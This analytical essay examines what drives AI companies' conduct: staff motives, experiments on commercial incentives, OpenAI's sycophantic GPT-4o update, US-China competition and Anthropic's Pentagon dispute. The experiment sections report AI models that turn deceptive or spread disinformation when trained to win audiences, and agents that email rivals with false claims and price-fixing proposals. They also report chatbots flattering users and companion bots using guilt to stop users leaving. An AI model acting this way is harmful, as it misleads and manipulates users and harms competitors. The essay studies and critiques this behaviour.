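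Outsiders also hear mainly from people who publicize their reasons for leaving. Suppose 500 people leave a lab in a year, 50 of them over safety, and five of those say so in public. Outsiders would know why those five left but couldn't tell whether the other 495 left over safety, for a better salary or to look after a child. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused further reduce the number who speak publicly.

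### The employees' letter

Far more people signed the July 2026 statement asking for tools to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than press reports gave. Signing carried little risk, at least at some companies, because an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and a researcher at OpenAI or Meta with the chief scientist. At Anthropic, refusing to sign may even have felt riskier than signing.

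Comparing the share of staff who signed at each company would be more informative. A high share at a lab whose leaders stayed silent would be better evidence of conviction than the same share at Anthropic.

The text is still useful because the signatories explain their employers' behaviour in it. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao of OpenAI adds in a personal comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and that no actor will stop alone. This explanation from race dynamics comes from people who take part in the race and are well placed to know. It is also a comfortable belief for someone who fears the product they are building, since it puts the blame on the situation rather than on their employer or themselves.

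The request is modest because it covers only the tools, not their use. Some researchers would go further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Those who stayed

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head of alignment reposted the thread and called Coxon "correct" that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. The head of alignment kept the job. Lab employees have invited Kokotajlo to give talks since he left, and he told Mills that they keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

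An employee who shares Coxon's fear has a respectable reason to stay, because leaving makes AI more dangerous if the company would hire a less careful replacement. The employee also has a very large financial reason to stay. Even the employee will find it hard to separate the two, because someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares has a strong incentive to find the safety argument convincing. At Anthropic the two reasons overlap further, since some employees plan to give their shares away and can see the money itself as a way of doing good.

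Comparing resignations with vesting dates is one way to test whether money keeps safety researchers at AI companies. If many leave soon after their shares vest, or once they are free to sell after the November listing, money was probably keeping them. It probably isn't the reason they stay if they leave at a steady rate regardless of those dates. Companies have the records to make this comparison, but outsiders would have to piece the data together from public profiles.

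Hiring can change the mix of motives among a company's employees even if nobody changes their mind. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, many of them from effective altruism. Suppose 160 of the first 200 employees joined mainly because of safety, but only 20% of the next 4,800 did. The share who joined mainly for safety would fall from 80% to 22%, even if all the early employees stayed and were as worried as before. This matters for control of the company as well as its culture, because the founders may need the staff's support to overrule Anthropic's trust.

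Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision. Five sources are few for a company of this size, and former employees are more likely to be critical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could think this without accusing Anthropic of greed, since even a sincere company could be the most dangerous one if it leads the race.

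Job applicants' stated reasons need the same caution as employees'. Mowshowitz worries that when Amodei's recruits cite a responsible practice as their reason for joining, they may be saying whatever they think will help them fit in. A company that hires for conviction will also attract people who can imitate it, and interviewers can't always tell the difference.

### How much staff can change

Even if staff answered honestly, a survey would show only what they want. A researcher who trains models may know little about why the board approved a budget or a release date. Staff opinion affects a company's direction only when managers share it or fear the consequences of ignoring it.

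Pressure from employees sometimes changes what AI companies do. In 2023, the threat of mass resignation helped to bring Altman back to OpenAI, which investors also wanted. In 2018, Google employees wanted their company to give up a customer. More than 3,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025.

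Staff had this influence because skilled researchers are scarce. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can improve itself, "the companies don't need so many researchers". If that is right, companies will find it much easier to ignore a resignation like Coxon's, even though the person resigning will still give up a lot.

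## Experiments on competition and user demand

Companies face several pressures at once, so it is hard to tell from their conduct what a commercial incentive does by itself. In an experiment, researchers can reward an AI model for winning customers, change nothing else and measure how its behaviour shifts. They can also test whether users prefer a product that is bad for them, since that preference would give a profit-seeking company a reason to build it.

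### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated audiences. In the sales contest, the models wrote pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronics. In the other two, they wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. The training worked like this:

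1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personas, commented on the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

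They measured success by how often an audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. To measure harm, they used a larger model, GPT-4o, to flag false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Its labels mostly agreed with human labels on a sample of 100 messages, though it missed more cases of harmful encouragement. The table gives the results for text feedback.

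| Contest | Model | Contests won | Share of messages with each harm, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
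| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description doesn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

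The abstract makes some of these effects sound bigger than they are. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase in Llama's rate from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more false pitches in every 1,000. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and in two runs the rate was identical before and after training. The abstract also pairs this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, under which false claims rose by only 5.7%.

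The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is a more convincing result because it was so large, though its size depended on the audience. Disinformation rose 189% when El and Zou described the simulated people by biography, and 77% when they described them by age, income and similar facts. Populism and false product claims rose on average with both audiences, but harmful encouragement fell slightly with the second. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the harm came from extra training of any kind.

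Deception can explain only a little of the success in sales. Llama's trained pitches won 55.9% of their contests, but only 2.6% of the pitches contained a false claim that the detector caught. If all of those had won, instead of the usual half, they would have added 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain over an even split. Most of the gain must have come from pitches with no detected falsehood, so a company could discard the false ones and keep most of the extra sales. Populist rhetoric is harder to give up because it appears in a quarter or more of the campaign statements and may account for much more of their success.

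The training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. *Evolving Deception* (2026) similarly reports that AI agents optimised only to win drifted towards deception. Honest strategies could also win, but they needed adapting to each situation, while deceptive ones worked in many. Developers may therefore have to do more work to make an agent both honest and competitive.

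### Competing agents without special training

Some dishonesty appears even when models aren't trained to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models in a simulated vending-machine market. Typically, four AI agents started with $500 each, ran competing businesses at the same location for a simulated year and could email each other. They were told to run the business profitably, and their instructions didn't mention deception or collusion.

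Li and colleagues' classifier labelled 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. False claims were the most common. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that a competitor charge $3.00 for water "to keep margins healthy for everyone".

Agents sent more such emails when they were short of stock. Receiving one raised the odds of a misaligned reply by a factor of 1.65, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. More capable models, judged by the profit they made when running a business alone, were no more likely to send such emails.

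Li and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They had no comparison group of agents writing to each other without competing, so we can't say how much of the 12.6% came from competition. A misaligned email also doesn't necessarily earn the sender anything. The study is better evidence that a company can unintentionally deploy a dishonest sales agent than that the market rewards such agents.

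### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how carefully people develop a technology when racing a competitor. The 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

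Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. For a player who never chose safe development, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

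The payoffs may explain part of this. If both players choose safe development in all nine rounds, they split the prize and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and gets 110.4 points. Even in the 90% version, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so it is still worth about 99 points on average.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In one analysis, among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had made an unsafe choice. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which one team's carelessness gives the others a reason to be careless.

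The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful they would have been without one. And the risk fell only on the player who took it, while the dangers frontier labs warn about would affect everyone.

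### Flattery and what users reward

A company can have a harmful incentive even without a close rival if its users like something that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

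Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a disapproving chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute, read an answer about it and wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

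In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed the disapproving chatbot, one of two in the live experiment, to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may therefore have been rejecting condemnation as much as rewarding flattery, and might have liked a balanced answer just as well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often read neutral answers as approval. They also asked participants whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did, and someone who enjoys flattery in one conversation may be tired of it after a month.

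Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest". Users who can't recognise flattery won't punish a company for it, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

### Keeping users from leaving

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to the chatbots on each of six apps. On the five main commercial apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

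The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a public benefit corporation, but it also focuses on mental wellness and sold no paid extras at the time, so we can't tell whether its legal form was the reason. The audit doesn't prove that the other companies designed the appeals. Users create the characters on Character.ai, for example, and a possessive reply may come from the role a user wrote.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the appeals work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

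| Reply to a goodbye | Average time the user stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| The chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| The chatbot complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
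| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five appeals kept people in the chat longer. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Most of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

Customers reacted badly to the crude appeals, so a company that cared about long-term revenue would have a reason to remove them. But the promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and did the company no measurable harm in the second experiment. A company that looked only at these results would make its chatbot's appeals subtler.

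### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

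A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none of them reported flattery. But the usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

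The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, gives a more commercial account. The update won its trial because users came back more often, and OpenAI had made daily and weekly return rates key measures of success. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI has suggested. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, adds that Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, so the problem began before the April update.

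On its own, the withdrawal looks like a choice of safety over revenue, but OpenAI had made the opposite choice when it released the update. It had evidence that users liked the update and doubts from experts that were hard to quantify, and it acted on the evidence from users. It had also discussed the risk of flattery for some time without building a test for it, although it did measure whether users were pleased. A company can make that mistake without being greedy, but what it chooses to measure reflects its priorities, and the release fits the profit explanation well.

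The withdrawal is weaker evidence for the safety explanation. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT‑4o that had apparently increased use, but users were complaining and the old version was ready to be restored. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have done the same. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a subscription business also wants.

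OpenAI made a more demanding promise a few days later, when it said it would block launches over problems such as deception or flattery even if user tests looked good. To keep that promise, the company would have to hold back popular updates. A record of the launches it blocked, and how well users had liked them, would be better evidence of its priorities than the withdrawal.

Flattery may also persist because it's hard to remove. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry has the problem and that a full solution would need substantial changes to how developers train models. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update, and it sided with people whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.

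### How much weight developers give to approval

These experiments show what a commercial reward can do to a model if developers train on it, but not how far they do. Suppose a developer scores answers by combining user ratings, with weight *w*, and all other signals, with weight 1 − *w*. Let *u* be how much higher users rate a flattering answer than a frank one, and *a* how much higher the other signals score the frank one. Training then favours flattery when

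*wu* > (1 − *w*)*a*, or *w* > *a*/(*a* + *u*).

If *a* is 0.3 and *u* is 0.1, flattery scores higher overall only when user ratings get more than 75% of the weight (*w*). If the two values are reversed, the threshold falls to 25%. Experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues give some idea of *u*. OpenAI's account suggests that *w* went up in April 2025, but the company didn't publish the weights.

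Companies also use approval in a weaker way when they test finished versions on users and keep the more popular one. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A developer learns far less about what users like from five decisions about whether to release an update than from the comparisons for 1,024 products that El and Zou used to train their models. Popularity tests alone should therefore change a model slowly, whereas training on ratings from millions of users could change it quickly.

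Developers sometimes refuse to let a commercial reward shape a model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the job because it involved election content. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. OpenAI probably lost little revenue by refusing, and a scandal over election propaganda would have been expensive, so the refusal is weak evidence of its motive.

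Outsiders could learn more by comparing products that earn money in different ways. If a company's consumer chatbot flatters users much more than the business version built on the same model, the difference probably comes from what each group of customers rewards. They would first need to compare the two versions' instructions, since the company may have instructed the consumer version to be friendlier.

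### When customers pay for reliability

Customers can also reward honesty, but the audience experiments were poorly designed to detect this. El and Zou's simulated shoppers saw only the pitches and chose once. A real buyer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it, complain and shop elsewhere. A false claim is profitable only if *g* > *qL*, where *g* is the extra profit from the claim, *q* is the chance that the customer finds out and *L* is what the company then loses. If *g* is $2 and *L* is $50, the claim is profitable only if fewer than 4% of customers find out.

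For many business uses, *q* is high. If an AI falsely reports that its code works, the company using it to write software will often find out when the program fails. This gives AI companies that sell to businesses, such as Anthropic, a commercial reason to make their models truthful about their work.

Buyers may also want to avoid legal trouble. Price-fixing breaks antitrust law, so an agent that emails rivals proposing to fix the price of water could cost its owner far more than it earns. A business that understood this should pay more for an agent that never makes such proposals. Researchers could measure how much more by offering companies agents that differ only in price and in how often they are reported to make these proposals.

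Customer demand improves safety much less when customers can't see the problem or when other people bear the harm. Users who think a flattering chatbot is objective have no reason to switch, and a campaign that wins votes with disinformation may be satisfied with its AI supplier. Both conditions apply to the rare disasters that most worry safety researchers. A customer who uses a model for bookkeeping would never learn from ordinary use that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and would bear only a tiny share of the damage if it did.

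## Comparisons across countries and earlier technologies

An experiment can change what earns a reward, but not the state a company answers to or the economic system it works in. Both differ across countries and historical periods, so comparing these helps to test the security explanation and the idea that a different kind of economy would produce different AI. The comparisons are rough because countries borrow technology from each other. For example, Chinese engineers read American papers, and Soviet planners copied American computers.

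### American and Chinese labs

China's best-known labs have very different owners.

| Lab | Owners and money | Release of models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work | Open weights |
| Alibaba | A listed company that sells cloud computing and runs online shops | Many open models, but some of the largest closed |
| Moonshot | Venture capital and Alibaba | Open weights since 2025 |
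| Zhipu (Z.ai) | A spin-off from Tsinghua University, with private and state-backed investors; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | Mostly open weights since 2025 |

Leaders of Chinese AI companies describe their goals much as American founders do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main objective in 2025. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that funds DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT showed there was a market. That looks like belief in AGI, although a hedge fund can also use such chips for trading.

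All four labs build large language models and turn them into chatbots, coding assistants and agents. In a one-party state, a hedge fund, a shopping company and a university spin-off arrived at nearly the same products as OpenAI and Google. This is evidence that producing such systems doesn't require Californian culture or American investors. Beliefs could still be a cause, since the Chinese founders' beliefs about AGI are similar to those of the American founders. We also can't tell what the Chinese labs would have built without an American example to follow.

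The labs differ more in how they release their models. Profit explains Alibaba's open models well, because people who download them may rent its cloud to run them. It explains Moonshot's less easily, since Moonshot sells access to models it also gives away. But a little-known company may need free downloads to find customers, particularly abroad, where businesses may hesitate to send their data to China. Liang instead gave a cultural reason for openness, saying that publishing research earns respect and attracts talent.

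Safety practice varies within each country as well as between them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and Zhipu and DeepSeek got Fs. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which puts Chinese labs at a disadvantage if they report to regulators instead of the public. The grades also predate Moonshot's removal of hacking material, which shows that Chinese labs sometimes take precautions.

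The Chinese state has influenced AI most visibly by regulating chatbot output. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on political content, and many have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. Beijing has been less specific about AGI. In August 2025, a month after the United States published a plan titled *Winning the Race*, China released its "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. It aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027.

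### Is there a race with China?

American companies and officials often say that they must build AI quickly or China will win. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that this race is partly a story told to justify speed. China and the United States clearly compete in technology, but he sees little evidence that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence to dominate the world, and he thinks Americans have used the claim to argue against regulation. The story could also come true, because a government that hears its rival is racing for dominance has reason to start racing too.

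A popular version of the story is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage from it in which the people developing American AI believe they must continue "or they will catastrophically lose to China".

One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese labs say they want AGI, so there could be a race between companies even if Beijing isn't leading it. Another is that a state may hide its most important programmes. A third is that the origin of the race no longer matters, because American chip restrictions have given Beijing a strong reason to want its own chips, and each side can now cite the other's actions to justify its own.

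These replies show that a race is possible, but not that it determines how fast American labs move. If it did, the labs should have felt able to slow down when China was far behind. In 2023 no Chinese lab had a model close to OpenAI's GPT-4, yet Google and Anthropic hurried to catch up with OpenAI. The labs do respond to Chinese progress, as a company would to any new competitor. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

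The American government's behaviour is also hard to explain by the race with China alone. In 2025 and 2026, it punished one of its own leading labs and agreed to sell China better chips. A government that put beating China above everything else would hesitate to do either.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic worked closely with the American military before the two fell out. Anthropic says it was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous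 warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

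On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

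The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Google followed in April, and xAI also agreed to supply models for classified work.

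The table compares the limits in Anthropic's earlier terms with those that OpenAI and Google accepted.

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military and intelligence uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
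| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | AI "should not be used" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and staff with security clearance | No right to veto lawful operations, and a duty to help adjust filters on request |

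OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the company's deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's had. That is plausible for enforcement, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop a prohibited use, while OpenAI runs its model on cloud servers behind its own filters. But OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker, because it prohibits only what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already restricts. OpenAI added the explicit ban on domestic surveillance three days after the deal. By then, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had called the company's claims about surveillance "misleading at best".

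The Pentagon had wanted compliant models before this dispute. In records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government, the military asked for "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the phrase wasn't in the contract it signed.

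An anonymous source provided the details of Google's contract with the Pentagon. Shah (2026), in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, notes that Reuters couldn't verify them, though The Next Web says Google confirmed the deal. More than 580 employees had asked their chief executive to refuse the deal. A similar protest ended Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, but this time the leadership "dug in its heels" (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Google did leave a $100 million military contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review.

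### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures that month and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that its behaviour didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, an under secretary told Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "we are very close here".

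The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation after weighing it against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

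The two courts seem to disagree about the facts, since Lin accepted that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. But a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the government's disease control agency until Anthropic helped fix the problem. So the majority's concern is reasonable, even if Lin is right about why Hegseth acted.

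On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

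### State power and lost business

The state's power over military AI came partly from competition between companies. The government never made Anthropic drop its limits, but it could replace the company because other labs were willing to supply the Pentagon. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's terms, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel the companies.

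This is good evidence for the security explanation of military use, but much weaker evidence about AI development in general. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and the government kept discussing how to use the company's Mythos model. The Pentagon's contracts with the labs are also small. Anthropic's was worth $100 million a year, about half a percent of its annualized revenue in early 2026.

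The refusal put far more than that contract at risk. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would have been over a tenth of its annual revenue at the first-quarter rate. Yet Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements may be honest, because Hegseth's public order went much further than the formal letter that followed. But a company has reason to stress the damage to a judge and play it down to customers, so neither statement is a reliable guide to what Anthropic expected to lose.

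Even so, Anthropic knew about the threat for three days and still refused, while it was preparing to sell shares. Its refusal is one of the strongest pieces of evidence for the safety explanation at any lab. Its prospectus warns that the dispute could still do "significant reputational harm" and put off customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Hegseth blamed the refusal on "Silicon Valley ideology". Anthropic did appeal to its "deeply held values", but its objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, which better models could improve. Its willingness to support offensive cyber operations also shows that it accepted much of the security argument.

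### Chip export controls

Export controls are a clearer test of whether governments will sacrifice sales for security, because AI chips are so profitable. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced ones. Nvidia designed weaker versions that complied, and the US government then restricted those too. When it extended the controls to Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Nvidia opposed the controls throughout, so it's hard to argue that the industry shaped this policy for its own benefit.

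The US government later loosened its restrictions. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is also a security argument, but a government that thought a lead of a few months would be decisive would be unlikely to give up part of that lead for a share of the revenue. Beijing also put another aim ahead of speed when it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

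Export controls on advanced chips affected what Chinese labs could build. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money. Every lab wants to save computing power, but labs that can't buy more chips need to, and DeepSeek became known for methods that get more out of weaker hardware.

Anthropic supports the controls and has lost sales to security policy. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision may also have hindered Chinese competitors, so it is consistent with a profit motive as well as a security one. Anthropic had no choice about the export control directive of June 2026, which kept two of its models offline for 19 days, according to *Anthropic's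 $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings.

### Why numerically controlled machine tools won

Military buyers had a much larger influence on an earlier form of automation. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble examined how American industry automated metal-cutting machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers had two methods. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned a drawing of the part into instructions, and the machinist mostly watched.

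Noble argues that numerical control won because it suited the US Air Force, managers and engineers, not simply because it was better or cheaper. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts, paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop the method, and bought more than 100 machines for its contractors. Managers liked that it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office, and engineers liked the idea of a factory without human error. Noble also describes a General Electric plant that let workers run the new machines with much less supervision. By his account, the results were good, but managers ended the experiment because it threatened their authority.

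Critics reply that record-playback couldn't do what the Air Force needed. A machinist can't guide a cutter by hand along every curve of a modern wing, so there would have been nothing to record. This objection is strong for aircraft but weaker for the many simpler parts that ordinary workshops made. Noble's evidence about motives also comes largely from what managers and engineers said, so it has the same weaknesses as the founders' texts and emails.

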